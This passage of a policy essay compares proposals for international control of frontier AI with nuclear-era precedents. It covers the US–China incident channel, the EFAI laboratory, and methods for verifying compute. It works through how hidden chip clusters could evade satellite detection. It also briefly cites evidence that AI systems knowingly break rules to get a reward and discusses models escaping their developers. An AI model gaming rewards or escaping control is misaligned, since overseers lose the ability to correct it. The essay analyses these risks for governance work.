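Leaving China out could turn a joint project into one side of an arms race. Belfield replies that an alliance would alarm China less than a purely American project, because a single leader could not easily plan a surprise attack without the allies and companies finding out. The project could also share some evidence about its training runs and even admit inspectors. But his plan would still deny China the most advanced chips, and he concedes that Chinese leaders could feel threatened by what the project built. Brundage warns that China may be able to make competitive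 chips within several years, and withholding chips would then no longer keep China behind.

The shares offered under Intelsat for AGI would give China limited control over the project. Even if China bought the entire 23 per cent on offer, it could not block a major decision by itself, and the United States could make every ordinary decision alone. China would have to stop its own frontier training and trust the project. In return, it would get a share of the profits, access to advanced chips and a promise about its sovereignty.

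## What have governments agreed to share in AI so far?

Governments have agreed to much less than most of these designs would require. The United States and China have promised to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Seven European countries announced a joint laboratory on 2 December 2026. Larger groups of countries share chip supplies, test methods or scientific advice. None of these arrangements stops a member from training any model it chooses.

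The table places the main agreements on the four-step scale, where the first step is a promise of restraint and the third is a jointly owned facility.

| Arrangement | What governments promised | Legal form | Can others check? | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | To discuss risks and benefits | Public statements | Only that meetings take place | Below the first |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | To set up a way to warn each other | Public statements | No | Below the first |
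| Shenzhen pledge on military AI, November 2026 | To keep people involved in military decisions | An American minister's account | No | First, at most |
| EuroHPC, since 2018 | To buy and share supercomputers | EU law | No need | Third |
| European Future AI Initiative, December 2026 | To supply computing time for a laboratory | Public announcement | No need | Third, once it opens |
| Pax Silica, since December 2025 | To coordinate the supply of chips and minerals | Political declaration | No | None |

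### An alert channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but held no second round while Joe Biden was president. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea when Trump visited China in May 2026. Soon afterwards, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

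Chinese and US officials discussed AI again in September, at trade talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on creating a channel for incidents.

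The White House announced an agreement with China on the night of 25 September. Its fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement with little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both governments have put the channel in writing, though not in a treaty.

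If a faulty AI system in one country damaged computer networks in the other, the victim might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. A channel between the two governments would let the first country explain quickly, which could prevent retaliation. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The Cold War arrangements were much more precise. The 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. In 1971 the two governments listed events that each had to report to the other at once, such as an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, or unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems. Each also had to announce in advance any test in which a missile would fly beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

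The 2026 statements contain no such list. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If a model from one country does something dangerous, that country's government can therefore decide for itself whether to tell the other. It will have reasons to keep quiet, because giving a warning means admitting a fault and may reveal what the model can do. Similarly, the Dutch took years to tell even their Urenco partners about Khan.

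A channel also helps only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two sides addressed this problem separately at the September summit, where they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

The American government has explicitly opposed global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan notes that the United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

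### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

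Sharing test methods would be a modest but real exchange. A laboratory can explain how it tests a model for deception without handing over the model. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon would be harder to share, because a detailed test also shows what the weapon's maker needs to know.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him applying the pledge first to "any military decisions", then to autonomy in "major military actions", and finally to the launch of a "major military operation".

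The promise would mean very different things depending on which military decisions it covered. Warships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. A rule covering every military decision could forbid a modern version of such a gun, which neither navy is likely to give up, while one covering only the launch of major operations would probably forbid nothing that either government plans to do. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean an officer who studies each target or one who has a few seconds to approve a list.

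The Chinese government's text is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The text presents this as Xi's view of what the countries should do, not as an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. It also still calls the technology artificial intelligence. China may have accepted more in private, but Bessent, who called the pledge one of the trip's major achievements, had an interest in presenting it favorably.

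Biden and Xi had made a narrower and clearer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the new pledge would work in practice. Compliance would be very difficult to check. A foreign inspector could examine a drone closely without learning whether its software waits for a person's approval, and an engineer could change the software after the inspector left. A serious check would require reading the code and watching how commanders used it, which would reveal a great deal about how the country fights.

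The leaders also made no deal on computer chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for it.

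He saw no conflict between the military pledge and this competition, and described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two governments have agreed to discuss the risks of advanced AI, but neither has offered to slow down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Europe's promise of a CERN for AI

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources in the way CERN does. The EU and its members have since started several schemes:

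- **RAISE**, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million, is a virtual institute that helps scientists in other fields use AI.
- **Gigafactories** are very large computing centres for training AI models. Von der Leyen compared them to CERN when she announced them in February 2025. The EU asked for bids to build seven in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).
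- **IPCEI-AI** is a plan by 19 EU countries to put more than €10 billion into AI for industry, according to Krempl (2026), in *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*. The initials stand for "important project of common European interest", a legal category that makes it easier for governments to subsidise companies taking part in a cross-border project.

These schemes fall short of CERN, as critics often complain. CERN's own staff build machines on one site for a shared research programme, whereas a gigafactory offers computing power to customers with their own plans. Under an IPCEI, each government normally pays companies in its own country, so the money doesn't enter a common budget. RAISE has a research purpose but very little money.

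EuroHPC is closer to CERN in legal form. The EU and a group of European states created it in 2018 to buy supercomputers that members might not have been able to afford alone. EuroHPC allocates half the computing time on LUMI, its machine in Finland, to researchers across Europe. The countries that helped pay for LUMI divide the other half in proportion to their contributions. European governments had therefore reached the third step of the scale for computers before the recent boom in AI, but they had no joint team using those computers to develop advanced AI.

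### The seven-country laboratory

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is meant to provide such a team. Its founding members are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The European Commission is also taking part. Spain is not a founding member, nor are Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues would have included from the start.

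Governments are contributing computing time to EFAI, an AI research laboratory that seven European countries launched at a Paris summit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Initial funding is over €1 billion, and the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Eight European companies made a separate pledge at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026).

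The sums are small for AI. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted about thirty times as much for their laboratory's first three years. EFAI's private money comes to €160 million a year, while CERN spends more than a billion euros.

The computing time may matter more than the cash. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, puts it at 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. If that figure is right, its scale is easy to work out:

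1. A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million hours equals about 11,400 chips running without a break. That is a little under half the capacity of JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine, which has about 24,000 chips. The Commission's original plan for a gigafactory called for about 100,000.
2. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a real training run it might manage 40 per cent of that, or roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour.
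3. If the chips were H100s and the laboratory spent its whole year's allowance on one model, the training run would use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is about seven times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about a seventh of the level above which members of Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would need permission to train. Newer chips would raise the total, but the laboratory would need much of its time for smaller experiments. It could train a respectable model, but it is very unlikely to catch up with the American leaders by copying their methods on a larger scale.

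EFAI's founders seem to have planned for its small budget. Le Fil IA describes a laboratory that will study new kinds of AI system, such as models of the physical world. On that budget, this is a more sensible aim than matching existing chatbots, though a new approach may not work. Telecompaper, by contrast, describes a laboratory for frontier models that would reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. EFAI could succeed as a research laboratory and still leave European governments buying most of their AI from abroad.

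EFAI is meant to be a non-profit that does open research, so its members, like CERN's, have less reason to argue about who owns a discovery. But a better way to train AI has immediate commercial value, which most discoveries in particle physics do not. American and Chinese companies could read the same papers and apply the ideas with far more chips. If the laboratory found something important, its members would have to choose between openness and keeping an advantage for Europe.

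No member of EFAI has to close or merge a national laboratory. EFAI therefore belongs on the third step, with CERN, and requires less of its members than Urenco did.

### Chips, tests and scientific advice

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make the supply of minerals, chips and data centres less dependent on China. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in February 2026. Members promise to coordinate investment and protect sensitive technology. They do not pool computing power or AI models, and they accept no limits on what they build.

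Several of these countries would also be founders of Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, and Belfield's allied partnership would need many of the same suppliers. But Pax Silica gives them no votes over American AI. It ties them more closely to an American-led supply chain, which helps their chip industries but leaves the US government free to decide what American companies may train and sell.

The United States, Britain, Japan, the EU and six other members formed a network of government AI testing bodies in November 2024. China was not a founding member. The testing bodies have since run joint tests of AI models and compared their results. In 2025, for instance, they tested in several languages whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The members learn from one another's methods, but the network cannot stop a company from releasing a model that does badly on the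 tests.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the clearest example of a legal promise. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That puts it on the first step of the scale. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, so it leaves out the uses of AI that rival governments fear most.

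In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual meeting for governments to discuss it. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither can make rules. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organisation, with headquarters in Shanghai.

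## Which lessons from the earlier cases hold for AI?

International control has worked best where states gave up little they valued, could inspect one another safely or needed something only their partners had. Frontier AI in late 2026 fits this description poorly, though not in every respect. For example, large data centres are easier to find than most biological laboratories, and the United States cannot make advanced chips without its allies.

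### Governments do not own what they would have to share

In 1946 the American government could offer to give up atomic bombs because it owned the bombs and the factories that made them. Today's frontier AI models belong to private companies, and Zaidi and Dafoe list this first among the differences between AI and early nuclear technology. A government that wanted to hand over its country's AI capability would first have to take control of it from those companies.

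*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one way the United States might take control of frontier AI development. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can direct who gets essential materials and facilities. Without nationalising any company, the government could stop everyone else from training frontier models by reserving most of the country's AI computing power for its own project. Whether it could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed. A takeover might also make the technology harder to share afterwards, because a government that had just fought to control it would have a new reason to keep it.

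Companies also influence what their governments will sign. Chemical firms had helped design inspections of their own industry, but in 2001 American drug firms lobbied against inspections of biological sites. AI companies have so far behaved more like the drug firms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes technology lobbyists who told Congress that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

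The earlier cases also suggest why some companies might favour inspection. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If it could check how buyers used the chips, it could allow more sales. Chip makers would then gain from verification, much as chemical firms gained from a treaty that protected their trade. The companies that train AI models would gain less, because the limits would fall on them.

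### One company's spending against CERN's

CERN's founders pooled their money because no European government would pay for a large accelerator alone. The leading AI developers can fund their work without pooling money. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

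| Project | Money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $895 billion | Future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure |
| ITER | €22 billion officially; up to $71 billion if every member's costs matched the highest American estimate | Building the reactor |
| CERN | A little over 1.2 billion Swiss francs | One year |
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper | Initial funding |

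Anthropic's spending commitments would pay for about twelve ITERs at the highest cost estimate, or run CERN for about 600 years. This comparison overstates the company's resources, because the commitments stretch over many years and it does not yet have the money. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal more than thirteen years of revenue. But even spread over ten years, they would come to about 60 times CERN's budget each year.

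Cost therefore gives the United States little reason to share frontier AI, but it gives smaller countries a strong reason to share with one another. This is why Europe's new laboratory was easier to agree on than a worldwide one. Those countries can't expect CERN's results, however. In the 1950s, European governments pooled enough money to build an accelerator ahead of a similar American one, and EFAI's budget is far too small to achieve something comparable.

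### What could inspectors count?

Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model with enriching uranium. Both need expensive equipment from specialised suppliers, and an outsider can measure how much of it a country has. The chip industry is more concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of those chips. But detectors can pick up uranium at a border because it is radioactive, and chips emit nothing comparable.

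Koopmanschap and Barten think, in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), that inspectors could track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production, because so few plants make the chips. Chips already in known data centres are also manageable, since someone can cut the power as a last resort.

The main difficulty is finding chips that a government or company has already hidden. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but not necessarily to the buildings that house them. The large sites it has catalogued hold only 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

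Satellites can reliably detect a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because its cooling towers are unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit that a treaty sets. Two of the monopoly projects, MAGIC and Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, would ban unapproved training runs above 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP respectively. If an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour in practice, a secret site would need roughly this long to reach each limit:

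| Hidden H100s | Chance of detection | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very low | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Low | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Good, unless the owner conceals it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | High, though concealment is possible | 7 hours | 10 months |

Only a very large secret site could exceed the higher limit soon enough to be useful. The lower limit would be nearly unenforceable, because a cheat could reach it within a month using chips that no satellite would notice. A treaty that began with the higher limit would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient, so inspection would work best in the first years and then get steadily harder.

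These estimates may be too pessimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their 10,000-chip figure comes from one study of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. On the other hand, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that advances in distributed training could make it possible to split a large run across clusters that inspectors had exempted as too small.

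The chip industry may also spread, as uranium mining did after 1946. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip production to stay concentrated in the coming years, but American export controls give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

### Ideas and copied models

A treaty that limited only chips would leave researchers free to find better training methods. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

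Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas. Few people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher therefore lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research. Many involve watching or questioning people. The list includes rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, and permanent auditors like the inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant.

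Such methods can be slow. The Soviet germ programme employed tens of thousands of people and still went more than fifteen years without a senior defector. AI systems may also take over much of the research, which would leave fewer people to question. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

Stolen or published model weights would let a country skip training. Sastry and colleagues find no clear nuclear parallel, because a country can rarely build a bomb with designs alone. Pakistan had Khan's stolen centrifuge designs but still had to build a plant and enrich uranium. A thief with a copy of a model needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than its developer used for training.

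Weight theft is thus a larger risk for a joint AI project than centrifuge theft was for Urenco. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. A joint project could provide that help, but it would have staff from several countries and perhaps data centres in all of them. A member that withdrew could also keep a copy of the weights, and the other governments could not be sure that it had deleted the file. Russia, by contrast, could not take the ITER reactor home if it withdrew.

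### Checking a data centre without learning its secrets

Data centres hold model weights, unpublished methods and customers' data, all of which a rival would like to see. A government might therefore refuse inspection even if it meant to comply, as Coe and Vaynman's model predicts. Baker and colleagues look for devices that could reveal a violation and little else. One of their designs would work roughly like this:

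1. The owner of a data centre declares what its chips have been doing.
2. Sensors fitted outside the chips measure signs of activity such as power use, from which inspectors estimate the total amount of computing.
3. A small cluster of computers, which both sides have helped to secure, repeats parts of the declared work to check that it produces the declared results.
4. If the results match and the declared work accounts for the total, the chips had no time left for a large secret run. The inspectors never see the model itself.

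This method resembles the sensor that the United States proposed for a Soviet missile factory in the 1980s, but AI chips are much harder to check than missiles. An owner could invent data or code to fool the test. Nobody has yet built the secure clusters, and Baker and colleagues list further engineering problems to solve before the method could withstand a state determined to cheat.

Baker and colleagues propose two other technical approaches: devices that read the traffic between chips, and security features inside the chips themselves. The security features would require each government to trust whoever designed and made the hardware. Whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary spying need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. They conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent checks on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The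 scheme would mostly not cover smaller projects.

A recent review of Anthropic shows how sensitive even voluntary inspection can be. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research in October 2026. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. A developer would presumably give a rival government's inspectors less access than Anthropic gave METR.

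### Treaties that take years

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. The table shows how long the earlier agreements took, counting from the first serious proposal.

| Case | Proposal to signature | Signature to operation |
|---|---|---|
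| Antarctic Treaty | 11 years (1948–1959) | 2 years, to entry into force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 years (1969–1972) | 3 years, to entry into force |
| CERN | 3½ years (1949–1953) | 6 years, to the large accelerator |
| Intelsat | 3 years (1961–1964) | 5 years, to global coverage |
| ITER | 21 years (1985–2006) | 33 years, to full fusion fuel, if the current schedule holds |

At the pace METR found, AI would progress as much during three years of talks as it would have in six years at the earlier rate. METR studied one company and a particular kind of task, so the whole field may be moving more slowly. But by the end of even the fastest of these negotiations, AI models would probably be very different from those the diplomats had in mind at the start.

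The older agreements offer two ways to keep up with changing technology: temporary terms, as at Intelsat, and a flexible rule, like the Biological Weapons Convention's ban on a purpose instead of a list of germs. An AI treaty could likewise let a permanent body adjust the computing limit. The members would then have to decide whether some could outvote others. If everyone had a veto, decisions could be blocked, as when the Antarctic parties failed to renew a krill rule.

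The Antarctic parties agreed on mining before the stakes were high. It is too late to do the same for AI, because companies already earn billions of dollars from the models that a treaty would restrict.

### Does an AI lead stop being useful?

Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, more bombs add little to its security. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers had reached this point. Each could then see an interest in keeping the bomb from others.

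Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which AI would level off in the same way. Better models can help build still better ones, as METR's findings suggest, so a small lead might grow, though a rival might narrow it by spying.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses whether advanced AI could undo nuclear deterrence by finding a rival's submarines or running an impenetrable missile defence. It also reports a reply by the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligent AI directed them. If he is right, China could deter a US attack even if the United States had far better AI. That would limit what the leader in AI could force a rival to do, but not how rich or influential the leader could become.

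Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should not race for superintelligence. It could lose. It could also provoke a war, because AI is harder to count than missiles and two governments could each believe they were ahead. Whoever won might be unable to control the superintelligence they had built. A close race leaves less time for safety work and makes it harder for the leading countries to do that work together.

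Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended racing in 2024 by arguing that a large lead would let the United States slow down later to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan assumes China would not attack first and Washington would use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration has such concern for safety. Their second point is a good one, since the leader would be as tempted as everyone else to keep going.

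Their claim that China does not yet appear to be racing is weaker. They acknowledge that they base it on what Chinese officials say and do in public. Stalin endorsed strict international control in public while his scientists rushed to build a bomb. American officials who trust China's public statements could be misled. But if they assume that China is racing, they may start a race themselves.

### How good is the nuclear comparison now?

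Zaidi and Dafoe published their list of differences in March 2021. Seven concern the technology and four the historical setting, and several look different by late 2026:

| Subject | The difference in 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private companies lead AI; states ran nuclear work | Still true, with far more money involved |
| Secrecy | AI research is more open and international | Less true of the leading companies |
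| Spread | AI is already in wide use and easier to enter | Still true of using AI; training a frontier model costs far more |
| Seeing the danger | AI accidents are harder to picture than a bomb | Somewhat easier after recent incidents |
| Safety | AI is probably harder to make safe | Still true |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect nuclear tests and missiles more easily | Better designs exist, but most remain unbuilt |
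| Strategic value | AI has no obvious plateau | Still unresolved |
| After a war | The bomb arrived at the end of a catastrophic war | Still a difference |
| Visible harm | The world had seen two cities destroyed | AI has caused nothing comparable |
| Great-power relations | The 1940s powers had more sharply opposed interests than today's | Less true, given the dispute over chips and talk of a race |
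| Mutual knowledge | The 1940s powers knew less about each other | Still true in general, less so for secret AI work |

The changes make the comparison closer in some ways. Leading AI work has become more secretive and relations between the main powers have worsened, and both problems also hurt the 1946 talks. The danger is a little easier to see as well, though still far less obvious than it was after Hiroshima. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward.

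Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many do not depend on a close match between AI and nuclear technology. Some borrow ideas such as deterrence, some look for mistakes to avoid, and others use the plans of 1946 to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. Critics of the nuclear analogy usually say that lessons about bombs do not carry over because AI is a general-purpose technology made of software. Many of the works Hatz reviewed express doubt that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect software the way the IAEA inspects nuclear material.

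Hatz is right that a comparison can be useful even when a policy would not transfer. But a past failure is a warning for AI only if its cause is present again. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. This lesson applies well to AI because it depends on how governments regard a rival's advantage rather than on physics. Methods for tracking uranium are harder to transfer because they rely on properties that chips do not have.

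### Which precedent fits which project?

Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC proposal is the closest to the Baruch Plan. The leading countries would have to stop their own companies from developing a technology that might decide a war, and trust a new body with it. Inspecting AI is less intrusive than opening Soviet mines and factories to inspectors would have been, and countries could contribute computing power in stages more easily than bombs. But rivals would still have to reveal a great deal before they knew whether the others would comply.

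Forethought's plan copies Intelsat's system of shares and votes, but it too requires members to accept a ban, and it would punish outsiders who ignored it. Intelsat never asked the Soviet Union to stop launching satellites. To China, the plan would look much like Baruch's, except that the United States would have a permanent majority on ordinary decisions instead of a temporary monopoly.

Among allies, the Intelsat precedent is more encouraging. The United States shared satellites because it needed ground stations and radio frequencies abroad, and today it needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory chips. That gives its partners some bargaining power, arguably more than Europe had in 1964. That power shrinks once the chips are running, because an American company can sell its models worldwide without sharing control of them. Belfield's partnership reflects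 the allies' weaker position by offering them access but no formal vote.

The European proposals and EFAI resemble CERN in that they mainly require money from governments. The record suggests that such projects are feasible and can last, but it gives no reason to expect them to restrain anyone else, because CERN's members never gave up the right to build accelerators at home. The company that Tan and colleagues propose, which would merge the work of national champions, is more like Urenco and would face the same disputes over whose technology is worth most.

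Rendall and colleagues favour the smaller step of joint research on AI safety. They note that no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI, and that the United States shared information about locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. CERN's founders made a similar choice when they dropped the reactor from their plans and kept the physics research. Separating research that is safe to share from sensitive information may be harder for AI. Hatz reports a study by Jeffrey Ding which found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

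### Could a shock change what is possible?

Baker and colleagues think a disaster or a near miss could make governments far more willing to cooperate. They give the examples of an AI-assisted terrorist attack and experiments that gave clear evidence of a severe threat. They point out that governments cooperated quickly and deeply across the Cold War divide after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and did so again after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

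The events of 1946 suggest more caution. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was as clear a warning as any government could receive. It won support for ideas that would normally have seemed naive, but Zaidi and Dafoe describe that support as "tenuous and fleeting". The bombings also showed Stalin what the weapon could do, and he ordered his crash programme the same month. The missile crisis led to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, but neither superpower gave up its arsenal.

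A shock from AI might have a different effect if it showed that nobody could control the technology. Each government could expect to use an atomic bomb for its own purposes, but a model that escaped its developer would also threaten the country that built it. States refuse to share because they value being ahead, and fear of losing control would make a lead less valuable. This would happen only if the leaders believed the danger was real. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Politicians may still regard the idea as science fiction, and an accident could equally persuade them that only their rivals are careless.

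Any chance to agree on international control of AI might also be brief. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the American administration had given up hope of international control of atomic weapons by mid-1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. Engineers are unlikely to design, test and install a new system for inspecting data centres in that time, so governments would have to rely on whatever they had already built.
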